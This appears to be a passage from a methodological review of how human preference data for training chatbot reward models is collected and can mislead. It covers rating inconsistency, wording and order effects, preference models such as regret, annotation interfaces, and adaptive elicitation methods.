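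Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of near-duplicate exchanges in PRISM where the same participant rated both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

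They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including that greeting, because they could see no preference that explained the ratings. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artefacts, such as ratings of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt. The last was a genuine but unsettled view about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

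The 25 cases are 57% of the inconsistent ratings, not of all annotations, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only ratings that were already inconsistent, as they acknowledge. They looked for non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which made it almost inevitable that all 18 inconsistencies over greetings and other generic messages would be classed as non-attitudes.

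Some of these ratings may also have had a reason. PRISM participants compared several answers to their opening message, so they could rate a plain greeting 100 next to poor alternatives and 50 next to a better one. Later in a conversation, a participant may have rated "You're welcome!" by how helpful the chatbot had been until then.

The wider figures need even more care. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the participant rated two different texts and may have liked one better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool, because one of the paper's robustness checks uses the same similarity threshold but covers 43,933 pairs. In that check, 55% of the pairs were inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to each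 opening message would produce about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt. If such pairs make up most of the pool, the 55% largely shows that participants could tell different answers apart.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

For the framing test, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms by comparing the prompts' *embeddings*. These are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. In those four pairs, 7.9% of annotators' responses rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. In the three pairs that made the same request, 16.7% of responses rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to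 override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The three equivalent pairs gave very different results:

| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings | Responses more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

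For the app, individual annotators often rated the two versions quite differently, but these differences almost cancelled out on average. For the reactor, one version scored 15 points higher on average. Either the wording swayed annotators in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests. One prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly, while the other asked how to maximise power output, which may sound closer to normal operation. Neither similar embeddings nor one researcher's judgement can settle whether the requests are equivalent.

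The pair about executives looks the most consistent, but annotators rated it so low that each annotator's two ratings could not differ by much. Two ratings that average 6 on a scale from 0 to 100 can differ by at most 12, and two that average 85 or more can differ by at most 30. An annotator who rates almost everything near the top would therefore pass the 30-point test even without reading the prompts.

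### Filtering annotators by consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to compare annotators across many prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance, or spread, of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They then divided this by the average variance of random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as in a random group, which the researchers take as a sign of weak preferences or none.

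Dividing by an annotator's own variance keeps her from appearing consistent just because she rates everything near the top. If she rates every prompt between 95 and 100, her ratings have a small spread everywhere, so her ratio is about 1. But an annotator who gives the top rating to everything in certain themes, and lower ratings elsewhere, still appears very consistent in those themes.

Real distinctions between prompts also raise the ratio, as if they were inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about privacy, from how schools store grades to how to find a stranger's home address. A careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100, a variance of about 1,060. Another annotator condemns all five equally, rating each 100, a variance of zero. If random groups of each annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the careful annotator's ratio is 1.06, about what random answers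 would give, while the other's is 0, which would indicate perfect consistency.

The main finding is that the half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, which would bias a reward model towards permissiveness. But the same correlation could arise if some annotators rate nearly every prompt as very harmful, since the top of the scale leaves their ratings little room to vary. In the researchers' statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the variance and differences between annotators for about a tenth, as one would expect if some themes contain more varied prompts than others. Repeated ratings of the same prompts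 could distinguish between these explanations, but PluriHarms has none.

Ghafouri and colleagues' main finding is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They used a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. In their appendix, they count 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of annotators votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but they do not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. They also do not report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the annotators at random, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The paper's summary also describes a 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

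Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. If the ratio penalises people who make distinctions, filtering could make the model worse.

### Whether more data or better models solve the problem

Inconsistent answers do not always average out over enough annotators, though many developers assume they do. With enough annotators, random clicking pulls a result towards an even split without changing which answer wins. It can still distort a reward model's scores if it is more common on some pairs, such as technical ones, than on others, as in Xing's example of uneven attention. If every annotator sees the same wording, a larger sample cannot remove the effect of that wording.

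Another reply is that richer statistical models can account for the errors. Such a model can estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is. Converse used a model of this kind when he divided voters into those with fixed opinions and those who answer at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist but object that a single noise model treats different problems alike. An answer that depends on the wording still contains information about what the annotator values, while a non-attitude contains none.

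A model can include the effects of wording or order as easily as it includes reliability, provided that developers vary the wording and order and record what they used. Most preference datasets contain only one answer per annotator and item, so no model can learn from them whether an annotator would give the same answer again. Saravanan and colleagues proved a version of this for anonymous forced choices. Supporters of better noise models therefore need much the same data as supporters of validity tests.

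The cheapest scheme that Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items after the first showing, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents per judgement, 5% repetition adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are usually enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for someone who repeats her choice 80% of the time is about 18 percentage points either way.

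Inattention might also explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, but this is weak evidence if, as Tosch and Berger report, workers easily recognise such checks. An inattentive annotator may still have a stable preference that better pay or a shorter task could reveal, so a developer should try these before discarding the annotator's answers.

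### Different readings of "helpful"

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a user writes that her elderly parents keep falling. Answer A lists local services for older people, and answer B sympathises and asks how she is coping. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will always pick A, and one who takes it to mean supportive will always pick B. Both are consistent, and their different readings of "helpful" look like a difference in taste.

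A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Researchers can test for this with *differential item functioning* analysis, by comparing people from different groups who have similar overall scores on a set of related questions. If they still answer one question differently, the groups probably understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

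A developer could also ask half of the annotators which answer is more helpful and the other half which gives more useful information. If the split between A and B disappears in the second group, the annotators agreed about the information but differed over what "helpful" means or how much support should count. Personalising the chatbot would be premature until the developer knew which of these they disagreed about.

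Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms with specific ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", and giving examples of each. This makes the answers easier to compare, but someone must then decide how much each quality counts. An annotator who read "helpful" as "supportive" may have done so because she would want support from a chatbot, and she can't express that by answering a question about accuracy.

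## Experiments on the form of the question

The form of a question can change the answers even when everyone understands its subject in the same way. In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should forbid them. CBS News reports that 75% would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% would "forbid" them. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

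Respondents are generally more likely to answer "no" than "yes" to questions with "forbid", according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010). The verb may change their answers without changing their opinions. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* reports experiments in which people translated similar attitudes into different answers, and describes the two questions as equally valid. On this account, someone who mildly dislikes such speeches can answer "no" to both questions, because "yes, forbid them" expresses stronger opposition than "no, don't allow them". The log-odds of opposing the speeches were 1.1 with "allow" and 0.16 with "forbid", so changing the verb had the same effect as a utility gap of about 0.9.

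Comparisons offer some protection against this. If a wording makes an annotator stricter about both answers in a pair by the same amount, she still chooses the same one. Yes/no labels lack this protection, and developers use many of them, for instance to train filters for harmful text.

### Five ways to label the same tweets

The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly depended on the order.

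Kern and colleagues then asked whether such differences carry over to models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 American annotators online and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. The versions used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples, and three annotators labelled each tweet in each version. The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt to classify text, on the labels from each version. Each accuracy figure below is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%.

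| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
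| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. An annotator in a hurry can tick one box and move on without considering the other, whereas separate screens make her answer both questions. In versions D and E, annotators went through up to 50 tweets for one label, then repeated the same tweets for the other. They gave fewer labels of whichever kind came second, and the researchers suggest that fatigue may have lowered quality in the second round.

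The effect on accuracy was at most three percentage points. Models also did no better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the others. But the models differed in which tweets they flagged, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the offensive-language model from the single-screen version agreed with the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

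The problem remains when language models replace the annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs varied the order of the questions, whether the model saw one tweet or six at once, and whether it had to state its confidence. A model's labels agreed closely between runs of the same design (a median of 0.91 on a similar scale), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average, and asking for confidence, which was meant to assess the labels, raised it by 2.3 points.

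A developer who checked only whether the judge gave the same answers on repeated runs would have found almost nothing wrong. With a sample of 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive tweets is 1.5 points either way. When Reiter and colleagues also accounted for repeated runs and the choice of design, the margin grew to 11.1 points. No single correction would fix this, because the effects differ between models. Showing six tweets at once raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

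Reiter and colleagues also compared the language models with Kern's human annotators. The standard deviation of the label shares across designs was about 5.7 points for the models and about 3 points for people. But the two groups faced different changes. The human annotators never saw six tweets at once or had to state their confidence, so the comparison does not show that people are less sensitive to form.

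### Ratings, rankings and ties

Developers can collect preferences by asking annotators to rate each answer, rank several answers or choose between two. Ratings, unlike choices, show whether an answer is good, but they depend on how strict the annotator is at the time. If she becomes 15 points stricter between Monday and Friday, an answer she rated on Monday will get a higher rating than a slightly better one she rated on Friday. If she had judged them side by side, she would have applied the same standard to both.

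An annotator who applies the same standard throughout may still rate one answer higher but choose the other in a direct comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic found a similar mismatch between the prices people put on bets and the bets they chose. A chatbot answer's most striking feature might dominate the annotator's judgement when she rates the answer alone, but matter less when she sees an alternative.

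Rankings produce many comparisons at once. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes how the developers of InstructGPT built screens for both rating and ranking, and had annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36. These pairs are not independent. An annotator who misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last gets eight pairs wrong. The developers found that such closely related pairs could cause overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too exactly, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. A ranking also hides circular preferences, because the annotator must break the circle to put the answers in order.

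When two responses are close, a developer has to decide whether annotators may decline to choose between them. According to Shi, the interface that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 had one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". Training should treat these differently. The training penalty usually counts a tie as half a choice for each response. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model scores the responses equally, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 apart, so a tie pulls the scores together. "Can't tell" is not a reason to do this, since one of two legal arguments may be much better than the other even if the annotator can't follow either. Recording it as a tie would train the reward model to give similar scores to responses that are hard to compare.

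Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", bring back the problem of individual standards, because one annotator may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better". They can still help a developer who has enough answers from each annotator to learn how that person uses the scale.

### Partial return and regret

The form of a comparison can also change what people compare. This matters most when they judge an unfinished sequence of actions, such as part of a robot's movement or the middle of a conversation. They can judge either what has happened so far or how well it sets up what comes next.

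Suppose a vehicle in a game loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Each coin can be collected once. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 45. An annotator compares two three-move paths. One collects two coins but ends eight moves from the goal. The other heads straight for the goal and ends two moves away.

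| Path | Points so far | Best possible points from there | Best possible total | Shortfall from 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the coins | −1 | 42 | 41 | 4 |
| Heads for the goal | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

The points so far are the path's *partial return*. Most RLHF research on such tasks assumes that people compare partial returns, in which case they would tend to prefer the coins. The shortfall is the path's *regret*, the amount by which its moves reduced the best total the vehicle could still reach. People who compare regret would tend to prefer the direct route. Both models use the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry:

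P(path 1 over path 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(partial return of path 1 − partial return of path 2)))

P(path 1 over path 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)))

For these two paths, the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the coins, and the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the direct route. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret the choices. For example, if people prefer the direct route because it leads to the goal, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that something along that route was rewarding in itself. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) compared the two models and found that the regret model fitted people's choices better and led to better learned rewards.

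When luck plays a part, a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, differs from regret. It is the points earned along the path plus the best total that can be expected from the path's end, minus the best total that could be expected from its start. If a vehicle close to the goal enters a tunnel that leads to a random place, this is a bad decision and adds to regret. But if the vehicle comes out right beside the goal, its change in expected return is high. Without luck, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed.

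### Getting people to follow a preference model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer to fit a preference model, whereas most researchers who find a mismatch try to improve the model. They used a delivery game like the one above, with extra penalties for brick roads and roadblocks and a loss of 50 points for hitting a sheep. They taught every participant the scoring before the comparisons began, so they could calculate which path each model predicted people would prefer.

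They tried three methods:

- *Showing the quantity.* The screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use it.
- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised choosing by it and received feedback. A further experiment trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a space game with different points.
- *Rewording.* The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to use partial return. Another asked which reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to use regret.

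The table shows how often people chose the path that the target model favoured. The control groups saw no extra numbers, had no training in a preference model and answered a neutral question.

| Method | Target model | Control group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
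| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, game with random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the quantity had a large effect, but a developer cannot use this method because it requires knowing the rewards she is trying to learn. Training worked well for partial return in both games, but for regret it worked only in the game people had trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the regret result to mental fatigue, since participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game, and those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for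 improvement with regret, because untrained people already followed the regret model in most of their choices.

Rewording the question takes the least effort of the methods and had the weakest effect. It moved people significantly towards partial return, by about 10 points, but not towards regret. In the game with tunnels, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider the change in expected return. The question instead shifted answers significantly towards regret, by a measure that also accounts for how strongly each model predicts each choice. The researchers had chosen the main wordings by a vote among themselves, and this result suggests that developers should test a question before they rely on it.

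These percentages come from small groups, with about 40 people in each for the first method and nine or ten in each for the others. Each person made about 50 judgements, but the significance tests treat every judgement as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game, but after such uneven exclusions the groups may no longer have been comparable. The training groups also answered a different final question from the control group, so the effect combines training with rewording.

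Training also made people less likely to answer "can't tell". Out of 500 comparisons per group, the control group gave that answer 27 times, the group trained on regret 9 times and the group trained on partial return 3 times.

### Effects on the learned rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how often a vehicle that followed it would play almost perfectly. In most cases, choices from the groups they had influenced gave better results than the control group's. But results improved even where the method had not made people follow the model more closely, as with training on regret for the new game and the question about decision-making. Chance may explain these improvements, or the methods may have helped in some way that the percentages do not measure.

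Training people to use partial return in the same game made the learned rewards worse, although it had greatly changed their choices. The researchers trace this to a weakness of the partial-return model. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move adds 6 to any path of three moves, so comparisons between two such paths stay the same. But it also turns a penalty of 1 per move into a gain of 1, and a vehicle that earns points by moving may drive around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule out this error, and the training experiment had few of them. Results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs, with answers calculated from the true points. Training people to follow a model therefore doesn't help if the comparisons cannot identify the rewards under that model.

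### Whether this teaches people to say what the algorithm expects

One objection to training people to follow a developer's model is that she will learn her own assumptions back from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not discuss the objection in those terms, but they reply that they aim to change only how people turn their values into choices, leaving the values themselves unchanged. Any algorithm has to assume some link between values and choices, and it will misread honest answers if that assumption is wrong. They add that a developer might want people to follow a simpler model even if she knew exactly how they naturally choose, because the simpler model may need less data or be easier to compute.

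In most of the experiments, each group fitted its own target model best. If the methods had merely taught people the game's points better, the best-taught group should have fitted both models best.

This supports their account of what changed, but it can't show that training doesn't affect people's values. The researchers had told participants how many points everything was worth, so the participants' own values weren't involved. Annotators who judge chatbot answers do have their own views, and teaching them how to choose could easily influence what they value. Participants also differed in how much they agreed with the rule they were taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret gave their rule 6.3 on average and those trained on partial return gave theirs 4.2, so the second group was applying a rule it only partly accepted.

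That is harmless unless the developer treats the answers as people's overall preferences. "Which path has the higher score so far?" is a question about the game, and someone can answer it correctly while thinking that the other path is wiser. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different models. In their example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both sets if each were labelled with the question people had answered.

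Most chatbot training asks annotators to judge single answers, where the difference between the models largely disappears, but it returns in longer conversations. Suppose a student asks a chatbot tutor for help with an equation. One reply gives the solution, and another asks which step she found difficult. Annotators who judge the immediate result may prefer the first, while those who judge how well the lesson is going may prefer the second. As with the different readings of "helpful", a developer could separate the two judgements by asking half of the annotators which reply is more useful as it stands and the other half which is the better next step.

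### Interfaces for comparing long answers

Even when the question is clear, an annotator may be unable to keep track of two long answers, so designers have begun to change how the answers appear on the screen. Shi describes two systems that do this, both of which he helped develop.

DxHF, from 2025, uses a language model to extract the factual claims from each answer and lists the two sets side by side. Lines with keywords connect similar claims, and claims less relevant to the prompt appear fainter. The annotator can select a keyword to see the claims about it in both answers, reorder the claims or switch back to the full text. She then picks the better answer as usual. For the South African question, the screen could link "Cyril Ramaphosa" in one answer to "Jacob Zuma" in the other, and she would see at once where they conflict.

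The drawback is that another model now influences her judgement. If it misses a claim or fades an important one, she may miss it too. Kern and colleagues similarly warn that when a system suggests labels for people to check, annotators may rely on the suggestions instead of judging for themselves. Splitting an answer into claims also favours the parts that can be listed as claims. The advice to check the latest sources is not a factual claim, so it could be left off the list, and a list does not show whether an explanation is friendly or easy to follow. An annotator who never opens the full text would then judge only accuracy.

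The other system, Interactive Groupwise Comparison (IGC), also from 2025, is for judging movements in a simulation. It groups similar movements and arranges the groups in a circular chart. The annotator picks two groups, watches them side by side and chooses between them. The system marks which groups she has already compared and suggests others to compare. Shi presents it as a way to reduce the work of giving feedback without lowering the quality of the feedback.

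One choice between two groups of five movements produces labels for 25 pairs, most of which the annotator has not compared individually. If one movement in the preferred group is worse than everything in the other group, five of the 25 labels are wrong. Grouping therefore works best when movements that look alike are also about equally good. That may be true of a simulated walk, but two chatbot answers can be almost identical even though one gives the wrong dose of a drug.

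A developer can measure these trade-offs the way Kern and colleagues tested their labelling screens. She could randomly assign annotators to the plain screen or the new one and record how long each judgement takes. Some pairs of answers would include an error planted by an expert, and others would differ only in tone. A screen that splits answers into claims should help annotators find the planted errors, and the other pairs would show whether it makes them overlook differences in tone.

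## Interactive systems that choose the next question

Most of the surveys and labelling tasks described so far ask a fixed set of questions. A system that uses each answer to pick the next question can learn much more from the same number of questions. Suppose a single weight between 0 and 1 describes how much a user cares about accuracy compared with speed, and each question shows whether her weight is above or below some threshold. If the system always puts the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, ten questions narrow the weight to about a thousandth of the original range. Ten random thresholds leave about a sixth of the range on average, and matching the adaptive system would take about 2,000. Real users have many weights and make mistakes, which can greatly reduce this advantage.

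### Decision analysis

In 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which became a standard account of how to measure a person's utility for options with several attributes. An analyst first checks whether the attributes can be treated separately, such as whether a client minds a slow answer just as much when it is accurate as when it is wrong. The analyst then asks her to make a series of difficult judgements. To find the utility of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the analyst might describe a gamble between a perfect chatbot and a useless one, and ask what chance of getting the perfect one would make the gamble as good as having the 90% chatbot for certain. If she says 0.7, the utility is 0.7 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Further questions about trade-offs set the weight of each attribute.

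With ten attributes and four intermediate levels of each, the client faces 40 such gambles and at least nine trade-offs. Few people have thought about their wants in this form, and the preference reversals Lichtenstein and Slovic found suggest that her answers may not match her choices. Much of the work may also be unnecessary, since one option may be best for her under any plausible weights. Later researchers therefore looked for easier questions, such as which of two options she prefers, and for ways to ask only questions that could change the decision.

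### Minimax regret

Suppose a system has to recommend one of three chatbots. It scores each from 0 to 10 on accuracy and speed, and assumes that

utility = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × speed

where w is the user's unknown weight.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Speed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fast | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w |

In the 2000s the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a method that needs only the range of possible weights. Here *regret* is the utility a user loses when the system recommends something other than her best option. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on this kind of questioning, defines the criterion in three steps:

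1. The *pairwise max regret* of option x against option y is the largest value that u(y) − u(x) takes for any weight still possible.
2. The *max regret* of x is its largest pairwise max regret against any option.
3. The *minimax regret* is the smallest max regret that any option achieves.

Before the first question, w can be anything from 0 to 1. If the system recommends Careful, the user could lose 8 points, because at w = 0 she would get 2 instead of 10. With Fast she could also lose 8, at w = 1. With Balanced she could lose at most 3, so the system would recommend Balanced, and the minimax regret is 3.

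The system then works out how much regret would remain after each possible answer:

| Question | If she picks the first | If she picks the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful or Fast? | w is at least 0.5; recommend Careful; regret up to 1 | w is at most 0.5; recommend Fast; regret up to 1 | 1 |
| Careful or Balanced? | w is at least 0.625; recommend Careful; no regret | w is at most 0.625; recommend Fast; regret up to 2 | 2 |
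| Balanced or Fast? | w is at least 0.375; recommend Careful; regret up to 2 | w is at most 0.375; recommend Fast; no regret | 2 |

It asks her to choose between Careful and Fast because that question has the smallest worst case. If she picks Careful, the only remaining doubt is whether Balanced would suit her better. Asking her to choose between Careful and Balanced settles that, whichever she picks.

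With thousands of options and many weights, checking every possible question takes too long. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the *current solution* strategy, which considers only the option the system would recommend now and the rival that would cause the most regret. The system then asks about the unknown part of their utilities that could reduce that regret most. The paper reports that this strategy needs few questions in several domains.

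The system can reach zero regret while the weight is still uncertain. If the user picks Careful twice, w could be anywhere from 0.625 to 1. If a new chatbot then arrives with 9 for accuracy and 6 for speed, the system has to ask again, because the new chatbot suits her better than Careful only if w is below 0.8. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) avoids the usual form of minimax regret for this reason, and aims to recover each stakeholder's weights so that they remain useful when the available policies change. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has written yet, so it needs the weights more than a single safe recommendation.

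The basic method also treats every answer as correct. Suppose a user who cares only about accuracy (w = 1) clicks Fast by mistake. The system rules out every weight above 0.5 and asks her to choose between Balanced and Fast. She picks Balanced, and the system recommends it with a calculated regret of zero, although Careful would have scored 3 points higher for her.

### Expected value of information

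In 2000 Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed starting from probabilities, which a system could learn from similar people, instead of a range. The system asks the question with the highest *expected value of information*:

value of a question = expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer − expected utility of the best recommendation now

It stops when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set threshold.

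Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Before any question, the best recommendation is Balanced, which has a utility of 7, while Careful and Fast each average 6. If the system asks "Careful or Fast?", half of all users pick Careful. Their average weight is 0.75, so Careful gives them 8 on average, and Fast likewise gives 8 to the other half. This question is therefore worth 8 − 7 = 1 point. If the system instead asks "Careful or Balanced?", 37.5% of users pick Careful and get 8.5 on average. The best recommendation for the rest is Fast, which gives them 7.5 on average. The overall average is 7.875, so this question is worth 0.875 points. Both methods therefore choose "Careful or Fast?" first.

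The Bayesian and minimax regret methods disagree when the system knows more about its users. Suppose 95% of earlier users had a weight above 0.5, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the rest had weights spread evenly below 0.5. Before any question, Careful is the best recommendation, averaging 7.8. "Careful or Fast?" would raise the average only to 8, because nearly everyone would say Careful. "Careful or Balanced?" would raise it to 8.07, so the Bayesian system asks that instead. Minimax regret still chooses "Careful or Fast?" because it ignores how rare the low weights are.

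The Bayesian method can also allow for mistakes. If users click the wrong option 10% of the time and all weights were equally likely beforehand, an answer of "Fast" lowers the chance that w is above 0.5 from 50% to 10%, but later answers can raise it again.

The weakness of this method is that it depends on the starting probabilities. In the second example, if answering a question takes effort equivalent to losing 0.3 points, neither question is worth asking, and the system recommends Careful to everyone without asking anything. This is a good policy on average, but someone who cares only about speed loses 8 points. A developer who wants to serve unusual users may prefer minimax regret or ask more questions than the average user needs.

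Market researchers had been adapting questions since the 1980s, when Richard Johnson of Sawtooth Software developed *adaptive conjoint analysis*. The computer first asks a respondent how much she cares about each attribute. It then shows her pairs of products with roughly equal estimated utility, which seem the most informative because it cannot predict her answer. She says how strongly she prefers one product, and the computer updates its estimates after each answer. In 2005 John Hauser and Olivier Toubia showed that choosing pairs this way can bias the estimates, making less important attributes look too important relative to more important ones.

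### Critiquing an example

Many people find it easier to react to an example than to describe what they want. In *critiquing*, a recommender system shows a product and the user says how the next one should differ, for example "like this, but cheaper". The system then shows one or more products that meet this condition and otherwise resemble the first, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. In the 1990s Robin Burke and colleagues built a guide to Chicago restaurants that worked this way.

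A critique identifies the attribute to change and suggests that the user is content with the rest. A user who sees Fast and asks for more accuracy would probably see Balanced next. If she stops there, the system learns that she prefers Balanced to Fast, but not how she would rate Careful, which she may not know exists. Users may therefore settle for an option close to the first example.

A 2012 survey by Li Chen and Pearl Pu distinguishes systems that suggest critiques from systems in which users compose their own. A suggestion such as "cheaper but heavier" shows the user a trade-off that the available products allow, but she may not want to make it. In Chen and Pu's 2006 study, 36 people used both kinds of system to choose a product, then searched the whole catalogue for something they preferred. About 86% kept their choice after composing their own critiques, compared with about 47% after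 using suggested ones. The two systems also differed in how many products they showed after each critique, which may explain part of the gap.

Annotators could critique chatbot answers too. If an annotator asked for the South African answer without the advice to check the latest sources, the developer would know that she disliked the advice, which the developer could not learn from her choice between the two answers. A language model could then write that version, and other annotators could compare it with the original.

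### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

A large reward model has millions or billions of weights, so developers cannot work through every possibility as in the chatbot example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a rough substitute in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. To choose the pairs, they fitted three reward models to different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most about which clip people would prefer.

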